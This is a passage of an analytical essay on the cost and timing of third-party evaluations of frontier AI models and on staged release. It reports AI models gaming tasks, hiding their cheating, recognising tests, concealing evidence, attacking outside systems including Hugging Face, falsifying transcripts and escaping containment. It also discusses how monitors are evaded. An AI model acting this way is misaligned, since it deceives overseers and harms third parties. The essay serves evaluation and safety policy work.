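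The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which include some of the most capable available, had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, at 8.0%, so rates vary widely even within one company. Models with freely downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

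The design implies at least 125 runs per model. If there were only about 125, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in about one run (0.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in about five (4.1%), a difference that could be chance. Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other work. In September 2026 AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the model that did best in Gray Swan's comparison. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked systems outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Gray Swan and AISI tested different versions in different situations, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither result gives a general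 cheating rate.

### What it costs to check the runs

Evaluators could save a lot of work if models reported their own cheating, but AISI found that they often don't. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI therefore has an AI monitor review the full record of each run. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how many cases the monitor misses. AISI also has people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes.

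The cost of human review depends mainly on how often the model cheats. The table assumes 1,000 runs, about as many as METR uses to measure a time horizon, and a monitor that flags every run with cheating and no others. Three people each spend half an hour reviewing every flagged run, at $100 an hour.

| Cheating rate | Runs to review | Reviewers' hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8 | 12 | $1,200 |
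| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 80 | 120 | $12,000 |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 628 | 942 | $94,200 |

False alarms would add to these figures, especially in the first row. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, 18 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would need review instead of 8.

How fast this work grows depends on how much of each transcript people have to read. If they read all of it, the work grows in proportion to the transcript's length, which is an exponent of 1. If the monitor can point to the suspicious action, people may need to read only the steps around it, and the exponent could be close to zero. The monitor has to read everything, so the compute it uses grows with the compute used by the runs.

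The time the extra checking takes may matter more than the money it costs. AISI warns that this checking delays reliable results, which is a particular problem when developers leave evaluators little time before a release.

Evaluators also have to test the monitors. In autumn 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. At 40 hours a week each, that is 240 hours, or $24,000, the same labour as six human attempts at one 40-hour task. The cost is low, but the work needs repeating as models change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

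### When a pass means little

There is better evidence that evaluation awareness rises with capability than that cheating does. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats.

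In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) searched the internal activity of 15 models, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, for signals that separate tests from real use. The signals became clearer as models grew, roughly following a power law. But size is only a rough stand-in for capability, and a model can register the difference without acting on it.

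The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that some models act on recognising that they are being tested. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Recognised tests weaken a clean result in the same way as failures that an automated judge misses. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise a share *u* of them, *n* clean runs rule out only failure rates above

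3 / (*n* × *u*)

If the model recognises half of the tests, evaluators need twice as many runs. If it recognises 99%, they need a hundred times as many, and if it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. At 99%, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 300,000 clean runs instead of 3,000, which raises the cost from $30,000 to $3 million at $10 per run.

The growth exponent depends on how fast *u* falls. If *u* halved each time capability rose tenfold, the number of runs would grow with an exponent of 0.3. Nobody has measured *u* well enough to say whether that is realistic. The formula also assumes that the tests a model fails to recognise are otherwise typical. If only short, simple tests go unrecognised, for instance, those runs give little evidence of how the model behaves on long projects.

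Money is therefore usually better spent on making tests more realistic than on running more of them. Raising *u* from 1% to 10% saves as much as cutting the cost of each run by 90%. Developers have an advantage because they can build tests from records of real use. Outside evaluators mostly have to invent the files, messages and histories that make a workplace convincing, and a longer task gives the model more chances to detect something artificial.

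### Keeping agents inside the test

Realistic tests often give agents real tools and connections, which makes it easier for them to do real damage. AISI once ran a cybersecurity task that it had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. No damage resulted, but AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

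Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) described a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. METR searched its past evaluations for agents that had hacked third parties, and had found no evidence of any by the end of August. Even a search that finds nothing takes work that evaluators did not previously need to do.

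Much of the cost of isolation is fixed, because one secure test environment can serve many models. But the environment has to withstand the strongest of them, so it must become more secure as models get better at hacking. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can't guarantee that agents will stay inside under current systems. The software that records what agents do also needs protection, since a model that can alter the record can hide its cheating.

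Full simulation is a cheaper form of isolation. For the GPT-6 Astra test, AISI used Petri to simulate every system the agent contacted, so the agent could attack anything without touching a real computer. Most of the extra cost is tokens for the models that run the simulation. But a simulated network may contain inconsistencies that a real one would not, and a model that notices them may behave differently.

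Evaluators can prevent some of this with very little effort by confirming that a task has a solution before they run it on thousands of agents, although even that is difficult for some security tasks. AISI's stray agent had an impossible task, and so did many of the agents in the much larger incident at OpenAI that July.

### The price of investigating one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on many agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

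Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is more than 70 times the roughly $5,400 that one of AISI's full cybersecurity evaluations would cost at average prices.

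Computing cost far more than labour. Three people working six eight-hour days would have cost about $14,000 at $100 an hour. Even if preparation and writing took ten times as long as the visits, the computing credits would still have cost more than twice as much as the labour.

The investigators needed so much computing because they had so much text to read. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and there were also about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. Semafor compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, people would need 80,000 hours to read that much, which is a year's work for 40 people and would cost $8 million. Using AI instead therefore cut the cost about twentyfold.

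The saving made the analysis less reliable. Wijk and colleagues describe the AI agents that did much of it as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident, did most of the reading. The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those the investigators checked.

The inquiry also covered mostly a single week and left out earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. A search for root causes would require more. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At the same daily rate, 40 working days would use about $2.7 million in credits, not counting new experiments or salaries.

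METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Investigating each one at $400,000 would cost $17.6 million. METR can afford more than its 2024 spending suggests, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But that money must also pay for its other work, and most of the 44 incidents were probably much smaller and cheaper to investigate.

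The work of investigating incidents arrives irregularly, so an average per model would be misleading. The amount depends on how many incidents evaluators choose to investigate and how much text the agents produce. If developers run more agents for longer, there is more text to examine even if the share of agents that misbehave stays the same. Chip engineers also have to trace bugs to their causes, but evaluators may have to work from evidence that the agents have tampered with.

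### Could better training or better tools lower the cost?

Training models not to cheat would be the simplest way to save money, and Gray Swan's results suggest that some developers have made progress. Under the assumptions above for human review, cutting the cheating rate from 62.8% to 0.8% would save $93,000 per evaluation. It would also make the score usable again, which is worth much more.

It is difficult to tell honest models from models that are better at hiding their cheating. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on behaviour tests, but that it is hard to know whether training merely taught the models to game them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which removes one way models could learn to game the tests. A model could still learn the general signs of a test.

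METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. If the cheating rate fell, evaluators could therefore need less effort to review runs but more to find out why it fell.

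Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for success at tasks, to improve safety. No evaluation budget includes the cost of that delay.

Reading a model's internal activity could help with the problem that extra runs can't solve. If a tool reliably showed when a model thought it was being tested, evaluators could estimate *u* directly and set aside those runs. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Jack Lindsey wrote in its *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outside evaluators would also need access to the model's internals, which developers rarely give them. For now, such tools can help evaluators decide which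 runs to examine first, but people still have to examine them.

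## What does each answer imply for releasing models in steps?

If evaluation effort grows slowly with capability, releasing models in steps can keep working as its defenders intend, and doubling evaluation capacity each year is more than enough. If effort grows nearly in proportion to capability, the same doubling leaves evaluators about two years behind after three years. More money can close only part of that gap, because some of the work takes days or weeks no matter how many computers evaluators rent. Developers can also test less often, rely on monitoring, give evaluators earlier access or slow down, but each option has drawbacks.

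### The case for small steps

The usual argument for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. The company used to think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all mental work, would arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it initially held back for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI also argued, in a passage that *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes, that gradual release helps society adapt and that real use reveals threats and guides research on the next safeguards.

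The argument depends on the steps being small. If a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults should do only slightly more harm, and the developer can correct them before a stronger model repeats them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, cite the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents as support. The agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm when their behaviour became public, and the public reaction was fierce.

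Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view of AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) supports releasing models in steps, though they don't argue for it directly. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to change much more slowly, which limits how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, developers have some time to find faults between a model's release and its widest effects. But they also want defences that don't depend on models behaving well, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

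OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for example because models empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. Much of the evidence for that judgement has to come from evaluations.

### When an evaluation comes too late

Stepwise release works only if evaluators find a fault, and the developer corrects it, before the next model comes out:

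evaluation time + correction time ≤ time between releases

Suppose a developer releases a model every 13 weeks and needs six weeks to correct a fault. Evaluators then have seven weeks to find it. If they take longer, the next model comes out with the same fault. That model is also about 1.8 times as capable if capability rises tenfold a year.

If an evaluation misses its deadline, whether the model is released depends on whether someone must prove it dangerous or the developer must prove it safe. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, that the 2025 post tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that rule, an unfinished evaluation favours release. If the developer instead had to show that the model was safe enough, a slow evaluation would delay the release.

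METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how long careful work can take. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. Time horizons that grow tenfold a year double in that time. Anthropic may have heard the findings before the public did.

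Releasing models in steps works only if evaluations finish in time and developers act on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these faults without saying so, but outsiders can't confirm that they learned from the findings.

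### How much capacity do the steps need?

A simple model shows how much the growth exponent, *a*, matters. Suppose capability, measured by the time horizon, rises tenfold a year, roughly the rate that *METR Time Horizons* derives from models released in 2025. After *t* years, evaluating one model adequately then takes 10^(*a* · *t*) times today's capacity.

The table uses three exponents. The first, 0.15, represents nearly fixed effort and is slightly below the 0.2 to 0.3 for chip verification staff. The second, 0.7, is the lower end of AISI's range for tokens. The third, 1, comes from timing people on increasingly long tasks.

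| Growth exponent | Capacity needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Capacity available after 3 years if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | ×1.4 | ×2.0 | ×2.8 | 2.8 times the need |
| 0.7 | ×5 | ×25 | ×126 | 6% of the need |
| 1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | 0.8% of the need |

If the exponent is 0.15, evaluators who double their capacity every year have a surplus, which they could use to test almost three times as many models or to test each one more thoroughly.

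At an exponent of 0.7, evaluators can do 40% of the necessary work after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. After three years, they could evaluate one model in 16 properly, or give every model an evaluation that would have been adequate for a much weaker one. They would then have eight times today's capacity, which is enough for models about 20 times as capable as today's, since 8^(1/0.7) is about 20. Models pass that level after about 15 months, so evaluators are more than 20 months behind at the three-year mark. At an exponent of 1, they are about 25 months behind. A developer that releases a model every three months would release seven or eight in that time.

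Doubling keeps pace up to an exponent of log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. That limit rises if models improve more slowly. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, when time horizons grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling would be enough up to an exponent of 0.58. *METR Time Horizons* warns that the faster rate comes from coding tasks, on which developers concentrate, and includes a return to the older pace among its scenarios.

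The model also assumes that evaluators have enough capacity now, which is doubtful. METR attributes gaps in its published time horizons to limited capacity, and in May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If today's capacity covers only half the need, the percentages in the table halve.

### Why more computers don't always save time

Evaluators can spend money faster than they can finish some kinds of work. With enough computers they could run a thousand attempts at once, but the evaluation still takes at least

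preparation + longest single run + repairs and review

METR first sets up access, which for an unreleased model includes security controls. It then tries different tools on a small set of practice tasks to bring out the model's best performance, a step evaluators call elicitation. The main runs start only after this step. Including repairs and review, the process takes at least one to two weeks.

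In July 2026, testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped how fast they could use it. One full AISI cybersecurity evaluation can take 27 billion tokens. At an assumed cap of 2 million tokens a minute, the evaluation would take more than nine days, even for an evaluator with unlimited money.

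Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get little time and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary and they have to stay on good terms with the companies. A developer could give them more time without using more computing power, but it would have to delay the release or give them access sooner.

The longest run will eventually become the main constraint. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person and never stops, so it needs 8 hours for a task that takes a person 40. If tasks become ten times as long each year, it will need 80 hours after one year and 800 hours, or 33 days, after two. A two-week window would then be too short for a single attempt. Faster chips could shorten the run, as could teams of agents if the task can be divided. Otherwise, evaluators would have to use shorter tasks and extrapolate.

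### If progress speeds up

AI progress may be speeding up. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

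*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

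In the capacity model, an acceleration of this size would turn tenfold annual growth in the time horizon into hundredfold growth, if each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of points to the index. Doubling evaluation capacity each year would be only just enough at an exponent of 0.15. At 0.7, evaluators would need 25 times as much capacity each year, and at 1 they would need 100 times as much. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because METR measured one company's index, not time horizons.

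The assessment was slow but cheap. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, which would cost $110,000 at $100 an hour. If capability grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.6-fold in eleven weeks, so models had probably become noticeably more capable by the time METR published.

### Spending more and testing less

If the exponent is close to 0.15, developers mainly have to give evaluators enough time. At higher exponents, the obvious response is to spend more, as some companies are doing. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Together that is at least $400 million a year, four times what the UK institute, the US centre and METR spend in total. Adding it would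 make outside evaluation about five times as large, which would cover one year of growth at an exponent of 0.7.

It is also unclear who would pay for larger evaluation budgets. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Evaluators funded by a developer have a reason to avoid displeasing it, and public money usually arrives more slowly.

Another option is to test only what changed since the last model. Chip companies do this when they reuse verified blocks, but a language model has no comparable blocks. Further training to improve its coding can also change how it handles medical questions or whether it cheats, so evaluators don't know in advance what changed. They can run automated tests on old abilities and use human testers for new ones, but they risk missing a change that nobody thought to test for.

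Skipping tests of unchanged abilities also helps only for a while. At an exponent of 0.7, if evaluation capacity doubles each year, the ratio of work needed to capacity grows 2.5-fold each year. If skipping those tests cut the work in half, it would offset nine months of that growth.

### Choosing when to test

Developers could run a full evaluation only when a model has become substantially more capable, or only at fixed intervals. Existing rules use both kinds of trigger.

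OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes how the company increased its testing as a model approached a threshold. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach a critical level of cybersecurity capability, then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. It concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level and that the release needed stronger safeguards.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress, as in force since July 2026. A model meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly explains the difference. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November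 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, developers that sign it evaluate a model fully before putting it on the European market. They also run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for instance by time, the amount of computing used in training, or stage of development. They normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

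If evaluators test every six months, capability rises 3.2-fold between tests when it grows tenfold a year, and tenfold when it grows a hundredfold a year. If they test at every fourfold rise in capability, the jump between tests stays the same, but the same acceleration shortens the interval from about seven months to under four. A capability trigger is therefore safer, but evaluators lose a predictable workload when they are busiest.

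A capability trigger also needs a quick and easy way to measure when a model has reached the next step, and shortened tests can miss a new ability. The trigger also reveals little about behaviour. The large differences between models from one company suggest that a new version with the same abilities may cheat much more than the old one. A sensible rule would add a short behaviour test at every release.

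### Relying on monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in use can reveal failures too rare for any affordable test to find, such as one that happens once in a million runs. If people run the model 10 million times a day, that failure happens about ten times a day, and users pay for the runs. Monitoring also doesn't depend on building a test that the model can't distinguish from real use.

With monitoring, the harm happens before the developer can correct the failure. If a developer needs a week to notice and correct that failure, it happens about 70 times. That may be acceptable if each failure deletes a file, but not if each one helps somebody build a weapon. Monitoring also stops working when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on private computers and nobody can withdraw it.

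A developer can combine monitoring with other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out controls for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after public release. These controls reduce how much depends on the evaluation before release, but each one needs testing too.

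### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal evaluations. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. If he is right, even a perfect test before each release comes too late, and small steps between releases don't limit the harm.

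The attack on Hugging Face supports him, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor's training, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose earlier work focused on widespread use, now admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

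The best reply is that developers can also release models in steps inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of employees access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

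This reply answers Hobbhahn only where the developer limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does. OpenAI published its account in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, in which the isolation of its agents failed. A developer can learn from small steps only if a bad step does little harm. Inside a company, that depends on security as well as on the model's abilities.

Hobbhahn's objection is also stronger for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes, which can happen before release, than for the risk of misuse. Criminals and careless customers usually can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so testing safeguards before release is still useful against misuse.

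If evaluators test a model at four points in its development instead of once at the end, the effort quadruples at any level of capability, but the exponent relating effort to capability stays the same.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer while it trains and uses a model. This saves more calendar time than any other response. A four-month assessment that starts four months before release does not delay the release, and the developer can correct faults while training continues.

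Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment, workspace and internal tools, but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

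OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Their tasks are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
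- **Transluce** has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans another test of the company's monitoring.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

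The labour is a small expense for a developer. Six people working for four months put in about 4,000 hours, which at $100 an hour costs $400,000, or 0.04% of a $1 billion development cost. Assessing fifteen frontier models a year this way would take about 30 full-time people. It may be harder to recruit that many people with the right skills and no ties to the developers than to cover their pay.

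The main weakness is the developer's control over what evaluators see and publish. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

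Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. Under the conditions he quotes from Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

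Embedded work is also harder to compare across companies than a standard test, because each team has different access and asks different questions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related argument that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The model keeps changing during development, so a finding from the second month may not hold for the released version, and evaluators would still need a short final test.

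### Slower releases or slower development

If a developer releases a model every six months instead of every three months, it needs half as many evaluations and evaluators have more time for each. But if it keeps developing at the same pace, each release is 3.2 times as capable as the last instead of 1.8 times. Larger steps weaken the original case for iterative deployment. The developer's employees also use the stronger models for months while the public learns nothing from them.

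Slowing development itself avoids this problem. If evaluation capacity doubles each year, evaluators can keep up with capability growth of up to 2.7-fold a year at an exponent of 0.7, or 2-fold at an exponent of 1. Both limits are below the 3.3-fold annual growth of 2019 to 2025, so returning to that pace would not quite be enough.

OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down to study AI systems more carefully as those systems get closer to improving themselves. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they warn against making the status quo a goal in itself. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

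A general slowdown delays the benefits of better models, including better tools for evaluation. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and if those rivals test less, the most capable models could be less thoroughly evaluated than before.
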